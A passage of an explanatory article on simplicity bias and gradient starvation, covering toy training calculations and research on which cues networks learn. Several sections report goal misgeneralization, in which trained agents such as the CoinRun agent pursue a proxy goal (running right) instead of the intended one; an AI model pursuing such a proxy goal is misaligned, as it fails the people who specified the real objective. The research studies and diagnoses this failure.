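# Simplicity bias, gradient starvation and whether trained networks use one cue or several

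## What has to be established: one cue, several cues, or no definite answer

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to rely on features of their input that a simple function can use. Gradient starvation is a related effect of training. Once a network can get the right answers from one feature, the errors that would have led it to learn a second mostly disappear, so it learns the second only partly or not at all. Both effects matter when the training data contain two cues, meaning features that each predict the right answer. A network trained on such data may depend on one cue, on both, or on one with the other as a backup, and it can score equally well on similar data in each case.

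The cases differ when the cues no longer coincide. Usually the designers intended one cue or goal, the target, and the other, the proxy, merely coincided with it during training. Predicting how the network will behave in new conditions requires finding out which of the two it follows, and whether that question has a definite answer.

### Two agents whose cues came apart

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and tries to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to make rewarded actions more likely. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

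They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had correctly been given for getting the coin throughout, but in the training levels, going right earned exactly the same reward.

"The agent ignores the coin" is a good but slightly inexact summary of this result. Langosco and colleagues also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their agent missed it less often than that, so the coin may have slightly influenced its path, even though the right-hand end dominated.

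In their maze experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so position could not serve as a cue. At test time the maze held a yellow gem and a red line instead, so the agent could match the old goal in colour or in shape but not in both. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the designers meant the goal to be a yellow thing or a line, and the training reward was the same under either reading.

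### What training adjusts

A neural network is a large formula arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. In a classifier, the last layer produces a raw score for each possible answer, called a logit, which a further formula converts to a probability. With only two answers, one logit is enough. It equals the natural logarithm of the odds, so a logit of zero means even odds. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a 90% probability, which means odds of 9 to 1 and a logit of about 2.2.

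The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The gradient is how fast the loss would change if each weight changed a little. Training computes the gradient, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Reinforcement learning has no list of right answers, so training adjusts the weights to favour actions that brought more reward than expected.

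The training procedure does not specify which cues a network should use. Two networks with the same outputs on the training examples have the same loss, even if they use different features of the input to produce those outputs.

### Four cells, two of them empty

Suppose a classifier classifies pictures of objects that vary in colour (red or blue) and shape (circle or square). In training, every red object is a circle labelled 1, and every blue object is a square labelled 2.

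| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | in training, answer 1 | never seen: colour points to 1, shape to 2 |
| **Blue** | never seen: colour points to 2, shape to 1 | in training, answer 2 |

When two cues are perfectly correlated in training, the training data fill only the diagonal of this grid. The two empty cells are conflict cases, inputs on which the cues point to different outputs. In the maze experiment, the yellow gem and the red line were both conflict cases, and the agent encountered them together.

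Each empty cell can take either answer, so exactly four rules fit the training data perfectly. One follows colour and one follows shape. A third gives 1 for anything that is red or a circle, and a fourth gives 1 only for red circles. The last two depend on both cues, so neither can be classified as a colour rule or a shape rule.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, use the grid to measure how closely a network follows each cue. They train a network on the diagonal alone, then label all the cells once by each cue and compute the network's accuracy under each labelling. In the two-by-two case, a network that follows colour alone scores 100% by colour and 50% by shape. The red-or-circle rule scores 75% on both. They prove that no network can score 100% on two cues at once, since the two cues give different labels in the empty cells. On images with three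 values per cue, two of the three kinds of network they trained scored near 100% for colour and near 33%, which is chance, for every other cue.

The grid covers only the cues that researchers thought to include. When Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label, none of the three cues accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on the diagonal, and the researchers suspected a further, unlabelled cue. The same problem arises in CoinRun, where an agent that runs to the end of the level might be heading right or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases, which showed that its proxy was "move right".

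### Three kinds of use and three questions

The table shows how four toy networks depend on two cues, A and B, by giving each network's probability of answering "yes". Each cue has the value +1 when it points to "yes", −1 when it points to "no" and 0 when it is removed from the input.

| How the network computes its logit | A and B both point to yes | A points to yes, B to no | A removed, B points to yes |
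|---|---|---|---|
| 4A | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| 2A + 2B | 98% | 50% | 88% |
| 3A + B | 98% | 88% | 73% |
| 4A, but 4B if A is missing | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The first network shows exclusive use, in which the output changes with one cue but not the other. The two middle networks show shared use, in which several cues each contribute to the output. The last network shows backup use, in which a second cue (or a second internal route) affects the output only when the first is missing.

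All four networks behave identically on the training data. Conflict cases expose the evenly shared network, but the other three all give the answer that A points to, so a tester who recorded only the final answer would call all three "A-followers". Yet one of them also uses B on every input, and another performs just as well using B when A is gone. Removing A separates them, and a tester who never tries it will not find the backup.

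"Which cue does the network use?" is therefore three questions. The first, which cue decides the output, can be answered with conflict cases. The second is which cues the network represents. A cue is decodable if a simple classifier can be trained to recover it from the network's activations, the numbers its neurons pass along. The third is which internal routes could take over if the usual one failed. Answering it requires ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the input or the network to see what changes.

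The answers can differ for the same network. Researchers test image classifiers on pictures that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, and many standard networks classify these pictures by texture. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that the intermediate layers of such a network may still encode shape. It adds that these tests measure which cue dominates when the two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. In the 3A + B network, for example, A determines the output whenever the cues conflict, yet B contributes a quarter of the logit on ordinary inputs.

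### Undetermined by the data, or indeterminate in the network

"Nobody knows whether it learned the target or the proxy" can describe two quite different troubles, and people often run them together.

The training data may not determine which network results. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They retrained working systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The retrained copies scored about the same on ordinary test data, but their scores varied on stress tests, which probe particular behaviours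 outside the training conditions.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for goals in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if exactly the same behaviour is optimal for both in every training situation. They prove that if a training method may return any agent that is capable in such an environment, it may return one that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere.

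Real training methods are biased towards some solutions, and simplicity bias is one example. Langosco and colleagues saw the same proxies across several random seeds, so the result can be fairly predictable even when the data don't determine it. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that some preferences changed with the seed when they retrained a simplified version of the maze agent.

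Even when the training data are ambiguous, the finished network still has one particular set of weights and will produce an answer when shown a red square. The ambiguity is a reason to test the network, and testing can show which cue or cues it uses.

The other problem remains even after testing, because the finished network may depend on both cues. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a single network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues then placed it elsewhere and examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in about 71% of these mazes, but in others it headed for the corner, with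 the same weights.

The network's choices were partly predictable from three measurements of distance in the maze, which gave 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the number of steps needed to reach it. The rule is rough, since it fails in nearly a fifth of cases, but it describes this network better than saying that it simply heads for the cheese or for the corner.

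One could reply that the network has a single goal after all, only a complicated one: cheese if it is near, otherwise the corner. That is a fair description, and probably the one to report. It is still neither the target nor the proxy. (Inside the network, eleven of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the position of the cheese. This is redundant encoding, the same cue represented in several places, and it gives no evidence of a second goal. The evidence for two goals came from behaviour.)

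The mixture can also be a matter of degree. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples in a small world where monsters chased it and shields protected it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time. The agent could therefore do well by always preferring shields, by preferring them only while there were monsters, or by following a range of policies in between. In 200-step episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples than it could have. But its preference for shields was weaker than if it had learned to prefer them always, so its behaviour fell somewhere between the two policies.

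Different parts of a network can rely on different cues, so asking which cue the whole network uses can be too coarse. The CoinRun agent had one component that selected actions and another that estimated how much reward lay ahead, and the two had learned different proxies. The reward estimates were highest when the agent was at the end wall, yet the action component moved the agent through the wall and onwards.

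Averages over several networks hide whether there is a definite answer for each network. Suppose ten retrained copies of a classifier, taken together, classify half the conflict cases by colour and half by shape. If five copies follow colour every time and five follow shape every time, there is a definite answer for each copy but not for the training procedure. If all ten switch between cues from input to input, there is no definite answer for any of them. The figures therefore have to be kept separate for each network, and preferably for each kind of input.

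Before training a network, an investigator can work out whether a second cue will receive any training signal once the first has been learned, and then predict which cue will win. After training, conflict cases show which cue decides the output, and a search of the activations shows whether the losing cue is still represented. The investigator then removes parts of the network, including several at once, because removing one of two sufficient routes may change nothing. It is worth repeating the training with other seeds only after these tests, to learn whether the findings are specific to this network or result from the training procedure. If the answer is still mixed, or the network uses the wrong cue, the remaining step is to change the training, either with methods that spread use over more cues or with data in which target and proxy disagree. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training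 levels was enough to make the agent far less likely to run past it.

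## Working out whether a second cue will receive any training signal

In small models, researchers can calculate in advance how severe gradient starvation will be. The calculation also shows what to look for in a real training set-up.

### One error for all the cues

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss. For each example, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer, so it is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one.

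With two possible answers, write y for the right one (+1 or −1) and f for the logit. The product m = y × f is the margin. It is positive when the network is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. The loss on one example is ln(1 + e^−m), and its slope with respect to m is −1/(1 + e^m). The fraction 1/(1 + e^m) is exactly the probability that the network still gives to the wrong answer. Call it q. Each training example therefore moves each weight in proportion to

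q × (how fast the margin grows with that weight).

At a margin of 0, q is 50%. It falls to 10% at a margin of 2.2, to 0.7% at 5 and to 0.01% at 9.2. The rule for more than two answers is similar. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) concludes from it that once the network classifies a group of examples confidently, the group's contribution to the gradient collapses, even if changing the weights could still greatly change the network's outputs on that group.

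Suppose colour and shape both indicate the right answer, and a network has learned colour well enough to assign that answer a probability of 99.99%. Then q is 0.01% for the example as a whole, so the shape weights get the same q as the colour weights, although shape has contributed nothing so far. The shape weights still move in the right direction, but at one five-thousandth of their speed at the start of training.

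So the training signal for a second cue never quite reaches zero. How much the cue gains before q collapses matters, as does whether the small signal that remains can ever add up to a meaningful gain. Both depend on how many examples contain the cue, how large it is in the input, and how strongly the rest of the network passes it on.

### Common cues and rare ones

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for an effect of how often cues occur. The paper considers a network with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) and a class in which every example contains one cue, while only a fraction λ also contains a second. Neither cue occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. Training stops when the network gives every example of the class some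 required probability.

They proved that the network's logit for an input with only the second cue is then at most λ times its logit for an input with only the first. An example with both cues moves the weights for both. An example with only the first cue moves only that cue's weights, and it moves them further, because the network is less sure of it and q is higher. The first cue's weights therefore always grow at least 1/λ times as fast. (The proof assumes that the two classes activate separate neurons and that the first cue starts with a matching lead.)

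| Share of the class containing the second cue | Highest possible probability for the second cue alone, if training stops at 99% | If training stops at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 51% | 52% |

A cue found in a tenth of the class gets at most 72%, although it is never wrong. A cue found in half of the class can nearly catch up if training goes on long enough, so this kind of starvation is severe only for rare cues. When λ is 1, as it is for a target and a proxy that always occur together, the bound restricts nothing, so frequency doesn't predict which of them the network will use.

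The same researchers brightened every dog in a set of photographs, darkened every cat, and trained a standard network to tell them apart. It scored 100% on new pictures altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, where guessing would get about half. They concluded that the most frequent feature had starved all the others. The scores do show that whatever the network had learned about shape was too weak to decide the answer, but they don't establish frequency as the reason, since overall brightness is also a much larger signal than a small detail such as a whisker.

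### Strong features and weak ones

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) gave a definition based on strength. The paper analysed a linearised network, one so wide that its weights barely move during training and its output is very nearly a linear function of them. For such a network, you can make a table with a row for each training example and a column for each weight, where each entry is how much the example's margin would change with that weight.

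Singular value decomposition writes any table of numbers as a sum of simple patterns at right angles to one another. Pezeshki and colleagues call each pattern a feature. The decomposition gives the strength of each feature, s, and the amount of that feature in each example. The network's response, z, to a feature is the sum of its margins on the training examples, each multiplied by the amount of the feature in that example.

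Feature i starves feature j if a stronger i would have left the network with a smaller response to j at the end of training. In symbols,

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0,

where the star marks the end of training. Their theorem says that the stronger of two features starves the weaker under these conditions:

- The network is linearised and has two possible answers.
- The loss is cross-entropy plus weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Without the penalty, the logits could grow for ever and there would be no end point to compare.
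- The two features overlap slightly, each belonging mostly to its own examples but also a little to the other's.
- Their strengths are unequal.

With equal strengths or no overlap, the features don't interact at all.

The definition of gradient starvation compares two training runs and requires only that the response to the weaker feature be lower in one of them, not that it be zero. In an illustration with two training examples, Pezeshki and colleagues kept one feature at strength 2 and raised the other from 2 to 6. Solving their equations with a weight-decay coefficient of 1 shows the response to the weaker feature falling from about 0.21 to 0.16. This meets the definition of starvation, but the network still responds to both features.

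A "feature" in this sense also differs from a cue, because it can blend more than one. If colour and shape always agree in the training data of a linear classifier, every row of the table contains the same pair of numbers. The decomposition then finds a single feature that blends the two cues, so the theorem does not determine how much the network will rely on each.

Their best-known demonstration used an ordinary network that did not meet the theory's assumptions. It had 500 hidden neurons and was trained to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that depended on both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just pass between the crescents, the network relied on horizontal position and ignored vertical position. Longer training, a different optimiser,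 ordinary weight decay and dropout (switching neurons off at random during training) did not restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on large logits, which the researchers call spectral decoupling, did.

The shift barely changed how informative either coordinate was, but it allowed horizontal position to classify every point correctly. Before the shift, every straight line left some points on the wrong side, so q stayed high for those points and the network kept receiving a signal to use the vertical coordinate. After the shift, the network could reduce q for every point using horizontal position alone. This suggests checking which training examples the leading cue gets wrong, since even a few can maintain the signal for another cue.

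### Two cues that always agree

The full calculation is short when the target and proxy coincide perfectly. Suppose cue A appears in the input as 2y and cue B as y, so A is twice as strong, and training takes very small steps.

In a one-layer model with one weight per cue, both starting at zero, the margin is 2 × (A's weight) + (B's weight). The margin is twice as sensitive to A's weight as to B's, so A's weight grows twice as fast and is always twice as large. A's input is also twice as large as B's, so A contributes four times as much to the margin. When the margin reaches 5, A supplies 4 and B supplies 1. More training raises both contributions without changing their ratio, so this is a case of shared use.

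Now give each cue its own path through two layers, so that it passes through two weights in turn, and start all four weights at 0.01. What counts is the product of the two weights on a path, which starts at 0.0001. The speed of each weight is now proportional to the other weight on its path, so the weights grow exponentially, and A's grow at twice the rate of B's. If B's product has grown by a factor G, A's has grown by G², and

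margin = 0.0002 × G² + 0.0001 × G.

The margin reaches 5 when G is about 157.9. At that point A contributes 4.984 and B contributes 0.016, so A, the stronger cue, accounts for 99.7% of the margin.

For B to contribute even 1 to the margin, G would have to reach 10,000, and A would by then contribute 20,000. At a margin of 20,000, q has more than 8,600 zeros after the decimal point, so in practice B has stopped learning for good. Without A, B's path would have reached a margin of 5 by itself, though it would have needed a little more than twice as much accumulated correction (q summed over time), 5.4 instead of 2.5.

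The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table.

| Model | Strengths of A and B | Starting weights | A's share when the margin reaches 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 2 and 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Two layers, separate paths | 2 and 1 | 1 (the margin starts at 3) | 73% |
| Two layers, separate paths | 2 and 1 | 0.1 | 97% |
| Two layers, separate paths | 2 and 1 | 0.01 | 99.7% |
| Three layers, separate paths | 2 and 1 | 0.01 | 99.9998% |
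| Two layers, separate paths | 1 and 1 | 0.01 for both | 50% |
| Two layers, separate paths | 1 and 1 | 0.02 for A, 0.01 for B | 80% |
| Two layers, both cues through one hidden neuron | 2 and 1 | 0.01 | 80% |

A formula that Tachet des Combes and colleagues derived for deeper networks explains the effect of depth. If a cue of strength s travels along a path of N weights, its contribution u to the margin grows at the rate

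N × s^(2/N) × u^(2 − 2/N) × q.

One cue gets ahead because the cues differ in strength. With one layer, the power of u is zero, so being ahead doesn't make a cue grow faster. With two layers, growth is proportional to u, so the lead compounds. With three, it compounds even faster. Small starting weights give the lead more time to compound before the margin is large enough for q to fall.

When the strengths are equal, the ratio between the two paths stays the same throughout training. If both weights in one path start at 0.02 and both weights in the other start at 0.01, the products of the weights start at a ratio of 4 to 1 and keep that ratio. The random seed determines the starting weights.

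Cross-entropy does not favour A here. The factor q multiplies the growth of both paths equally, so it determines how fast training proceeds and when it effectively stops, but it does not affect the split at a given margin. Squared error, which penalises the squared distance from a target number, would give exactly the same split. Switching to squared error would therefore not help the weaker cue, at least when the two cues always agree, although Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on squared error are more robust because they lack gradient starvation.

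### The race between paths

The last row of the table shows that depth does not always lead to exclusive use. If a single hidden neuron receives both cues, the growth of its outgoing weight helps both equally, and the split returns to about 4 to 1. Depth favours exclusive use when the network processes the cues in different places. Such separation is plausible for colour and outline in a picture, but much less so for two cues that always activate the same neurons.

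Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, studied competition between paths in gated deep linear networks. Their layers are linear, but gates switch paths on or off for each input, so the network as a whole can compute nonlinear functions. The researchers set the gates in advance, which makes the mathematics tractable. On a small nonlinear task, their formula closely matched the training of an ordinary network.

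Several routes in such a network may be able to do the same job. They all learn from the same remaining error, and the route that grows fastest removes most of it. Saxe and colleagues call this a neural race. A route grows faster if its inputs correlate more strongly with the required outputs, as in the example above, or if more tasks use it.

With ten kinds of input, ten kinds of output and a task for each of the hundred combinations, their equations show a hidden layer that serves all hundred tasks learning at 100 times the rate of one reserved for a single task. The layers on either side of it learn at 10 times the rate. The route that all the tasks use therefore comes to dominate. They call this a bias towards "shared" representations, meaning shared across tasks. In terms of cues, one route pushing out the rest is closer to exclusive use than to shared use. By the same arithmetic, a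 proxy that helps with many training tasks could be learned faster than an equally strong target that helps with only a few.

The race happens only when the starting weights are small. When Saxe and colleagues started with large weights, the network could fit the data with little change to its internal representations, and no common route formed. They found the same dependence on starting weights with modified versions of two standard image datasets.

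The theorem about gradient starvation applies to linearised networks, the limiting case in which weights hardly change. In that limit, the two-path model divides the growth of the margin 4 to 1, as the one-layer model does. The theorem therefore proves starvation where the tendency to use only one cue is weakest, and networks that start from small weights may show far more starvation than it implies.

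### What a second cue adds to the margin

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make a different argument, which suggests that linear classifiers will use both cues. If a linear classifier can get every training example right, gradient descent on cross-entropy pushes its weights towards the max-margin classifier, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Using a second cue can lower that sum even when the first cue predicts every label correctly.

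In the two-cue example with one layer, reaching a margin of 5 through A alone takes a weight of 2.5, whose square is 6.25. The 4-to-1 split takes weights of 2 and 1, whose squares add up to 5. The split has the smaller total because squaring penalises one large weight more than two moderate ones.

When each cue has its own two-layer path, two weights with product p have the smallest sum of squares, 2p, when both equal √p. This sum is now proportional to the cue's contribution, and each unit that B contributes adds twice as much to it as a unit from A.

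| Sum of squared weights for a margin of 5 | A alone | A and B, 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 6.25 | 5 |
| Two layers, separate paths | 5 | 6 |

The margin argument and the race therefore lead to the same conclusion about these models. A preference for small weights makes a one-layer model spread its use across cues, but makes a model with a separate path for each cue concentrate on the strongest. If the cues are equally strong and the paths have two layers, every split between them needs the same weight norm, so the starting weights could determine the split.

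Puli and colleagues focused on a harder case, in which the target always agrees with the answer but the proxy sometimes doesn't. In their simulated data, the proxy agreed with the answer 90% of the time but was ten times as large in the input as the target. Another 298 inputs contained only random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the proxy agreed with the answer only 10% of the time.

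The classifier got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples. It scored about 90% on test examples where the proxy was right and about 30% where the proxy was wrong. A two-layer network trained on similar data also stayed below 40% test accuracy.

About a hundred of the training examples were conflict cases, where only the target gave the right answer, so there was plenty of error from which to learn the target. The classifier removed much of this error by memorising noise instead. If it sets its noise weights to match the random patterns in the conflict cases, the margin of each of those examples rises in proportion to the number of noise inputs, while the other examples are disturbed only in proportion to the square root of that number. With enough noise inputs, memorising the conflict cases takes less weight than relying on the target.

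The theorem shows that the max-margin classifier almost certainly depends more on the proxy than on the target if conflict cases make up less than a tenth of the examples, there are enough inputs relative to the conflict cases, and the proxy is large enough. The classifier still always gives the target some weight, because the target is a perfect cue and every training example pushes its weight in the same direction.

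Without the noise inputs, the conclusion reverses. Any weight on the proxy lowers the margin of the conflict cases, so the weight on the target has to grow to compensate, and the smallest-norm solution uses the target alone. Puli and colleagues point out that earlier theorists reached this more reassuring result by leaving noise out of their models.

None of this follows from the starvation theorem, which requires any two training examples to be nearly unrelated as patterns of numbers, because examples here with the same answer and the same proxy value overlap heavily. The theorem and the margin argument explain different data, and the results for the crescents and the noisy classifier need to be read together. Examples that the proxy gets wrong continue to provide a training signal, but the network may use it to memorise them. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to change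 the agent's behaviour, but in this simulation conflict cases in 10% of the data were not enough to change the network's.

### Learning in steps

Theory from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns the order in which networks learn features. When training starts from small weights, the loss often stays level for a long time, drops sharply and levels off again. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the usual explanation, which is that training passes through a series of saddle points and the network becomes more complex from each to the next. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, although the loss could still go lower. Theorists have proved versions of this explanation for linear networks and for some two-layer networks on particular data. It is still an open problem for the whole course of training in deeper networks.

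Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, analysed a simplified form of attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. Their model learns one feature at a time, the strongest remaining one first. When it starts to learn a feature, that feature's weight grows at a rate proportional to the weight's square. A weight on a three-layer path grows in the same way, so the compounding that shut out cue B also occurs in this simplified form of attention.

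But that model goes on to learn the weaker features, whereas cue B was never learned. The data differ in that each feature in the attention model carries information that the others lack, so learning one leaves an error that only the next can remove. When two cues are redundant, learning the first removes the error that would have driven learning of the second. Theories of stepwise learning can therefore predict which cue is learned first, but whether a second is learned depends on the error that remains.

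"Gradient starvation" sometimes also refers to cues that a network merely learns late. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) uses the term for language models that learn grammatical patterns long before patterns of meaning. It attributes the delay to the loss being much steeper in the directions that affect grammar, so that those directions dominate each training step. In the approximation behind this argument, progress in one direction does not reduce the training signal for another, and the model would learn the slower patterns with longer training. Late cues and starved cues look alike early in training, but they differ in whether the training examples still show a substantial error after the network has learned the first cue.

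All these calculations take the strength of each cue as given. In the two-cue example, strength was the size of a number in the input, but nobody has an equally simple measure for colour, shape or grammar in a real network. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews two well-supported regularities. Networks learn simple statistics of their data, such as averages, before complicated ones, and they learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Neither is a straightforward generalisation of the other, and researchers have not yet unified them, so a cue could be simple by one standard and complex by the other.

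## Predicting which cue will win

Researchers have proposed four quantities for predicting which cue a real network will use, and some need far more training to calculate than others.

| Quantity | What it measures | What calculating it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictivity | How often the cue agrees with the right answer in the training data | Counting, with no network |
| Availability | How easily the network can extract the cue from the input | In artificial data, researchers set it themselves; in real data, it takes the network's gradients on a few hundred examples |
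| Description length | How many bits it takes to specify a model that uses the cue | Many training runs on data made to isolate the cue |
| Feature strength | How well the cue does in contests against other cues | One training run for each contest |

### Availability against predictivity

If a target and a proxy coincide in every training example, they are equally predictive, so we can't use predictivity to predict which one the network will favour. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks favour the more predictive cue when predictivity does differ, by setting predictivity and availability independently.

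Each example in their artificial data has two hidden numbers, one for each cue, whose signs usually match the right answer. A cue is more predictive when the average of its number differs more between the two classes. To make a cue more available, the researchers multiplied its number by a larger factor before spreading it over 100 inputs.

Two noisy cues together predict better than either alone, so even the best possible classifier relies partly on the less predictive one. The researchers therefore measured "shortcut bias", which is how much more a trained network relies on the available cue than the best classifier does.

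When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks favoured the more available one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. When one cue was right 85% of the time and the other 90%, amplifying the less predictive cue 64 times as much as the other produced a bias towards it, and the bias grew as the researchers added layers. Linear networks showed little bias, but one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to create it.

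Hermann and colleagues found the same thing with pictures. They drew a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the answer, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to classify the pictures. The network relied too much on whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that shape was less predictive. On photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, it relied on the background more than the background's predictivity justified. Shrinking the visible background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds in unusual places.

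They also derived a rule for very wide two-layer networks whose neurons use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of amplification and class separation. Separation is the distance, in standard deviations, from zero to a class's average. A predictivity of 85% corresponds to a separation of 1.04, and 90% to 1.28. By this rule, the network will be more sensitive to the 85% cue if that cue has just 1.24 times the amplification of the 90% cue. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the two sensitivities first differ in a ninth derivative, so the rule predicts the direction of the bias but is little help in estimating its size.

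Under the theorem, linear networks have no bias at any amplification. When the cues are equally predictive, the function in the theorem still has the same 4-to-1 split as the one-layer model, in which a cue of twice the strength contributed four times as much to the margin. This split does not count as bias under the theorem because a linear network has only one pattern to learn from these data, and rescaling a cue changes the size of that pattern in the output but not its shape.

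The experiments probably found little bias in linear networks because the noisy cues often contradicted each other. The resulting errors pushed the weights towards the best combination of cues, which doesn't depend on how large each input is. A target and proxy that always agree produce no such errors, so even a linear network may not treat them equally.

### Reading availability from the network's gradients

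Researchers know how much a cue is amplified only if they built the dataset. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) proposed a measure of availability that works on photographs. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a table showing how much a small training step on one example would change the network's output on another.

The kernel breaks down into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with a number called an eigenvalue. In a very wide network trained on squared error, the error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ decays as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is time. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, the error along the first falls to 1% of its starting value while the error along the second is still at 63%.

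Lim and colleagues worked out the eigenvalues for linear networks on clustered data. Patterns that align with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. In a common version of the bird dataset, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, so the large clusters match the background and the network learns the background first.

Learning a cue first does not guarantee relying on it at the end, so they also calculated the final weights. If the cluster averages are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from zero, the final weight on a cluster containing a share π of the data is

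π / (v + π),

where v is the average variance within clusters. Take a cluster with 45% of the data and another with 5%. If v is 1, their weights are 0.31 and 0.048, a ratio of 6.5. If v is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, which are nearly equal. The common cue keeps its advantage after training because the examples within each cluster vary.

A penalty on large logits restored the curved boundary between the two crescents. But Lim and colleagues proved that in a linear network, a very strong penalty leads to the same boundary as squared error, which still favours the large clusters.

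To measure a cue's availability, they label each example by that cue alone and calculate how closely the labels line up with the patterns that have large eigenvalues. With g for the list of labels and K for the kernel,

availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² × ‖K‖).

In a sample of 500 training photographs from each of two datasets, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the correct labels. In a separate test on handwritten digits with a patch in the corner, availability rose as the patch grew from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels.

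The photograph results are weaker evidence of prediction than they look, because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions on test images, so they already knew which cue had won. They also warn that the measure can miss a shortcut. Moving a cluster further from zero, they add, speeds up learning of its pattern but can reduce the pattern's final weight.

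Availability also depends on the training method and the type of network. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes, on digit images with one extra pixel that gives away the label. Plain stochastic gradient descent learned the digits better than the newer optimiser Muon when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when it was bright, because Muon learns strong and weak features at more similar rates.

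In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) varied predictivity and availability independently in experiments on transformers, the type of network behind language models, and plain layered networks. Each cue was a parity, meaning whether certain hidden positions in a string contained an odd number of ones. Longer strings make a parity harder to learn, and flipping some labels makes it less predictive. Flipped labels hindered transformers less than plain networks, but long strings hindered them more, so which cue in a pair won could depend on the type of network. The transformers also had about 35 times as many weights and were trained with different settings, so architecture may not account for the whole difference. When the data contained just two cues and at least 80,000 examples, both types of network learned to use the better cue.

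Paren also lists rival definitions of a simple cue, such as one whose decision boundary needs few straight pieces, or one that a classifier can easily recover from an untrained network. These definitions probably agree often, but each requires its own measurement.

### Bits for the model and bits for the errors

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) combines a cue's simplicity and predictivity into one number, measured in bits. To send someone the right answers for a dataset whose inputs they already have, you could send a model that predicts the answers, followed by enough information to correct its errors. The length of each correction is the model's cross-entropy loss on that answer, in bits: 1 bit if the model gave the right answer a probability of 50%, 0.15 bits at 90% and 0 at 100%.

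The total cost of a model, leaving out randomness that no model could predict, is

model bits + N × excess bits per example,

where N is the number of training examples and the excess is measured against the best possible predictor. The theory is that a trained network uses the cue whose model has the lowest total.

Suppose a model that uses the target takes 1,000 more bits to specify than one that uses the proxy, but saves 0.05 bits per example. With 5,000 examples it saves only 250 bits, so the proxy wins. The costs are equal at

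N = 1,000 / 0.05 = 20,000,

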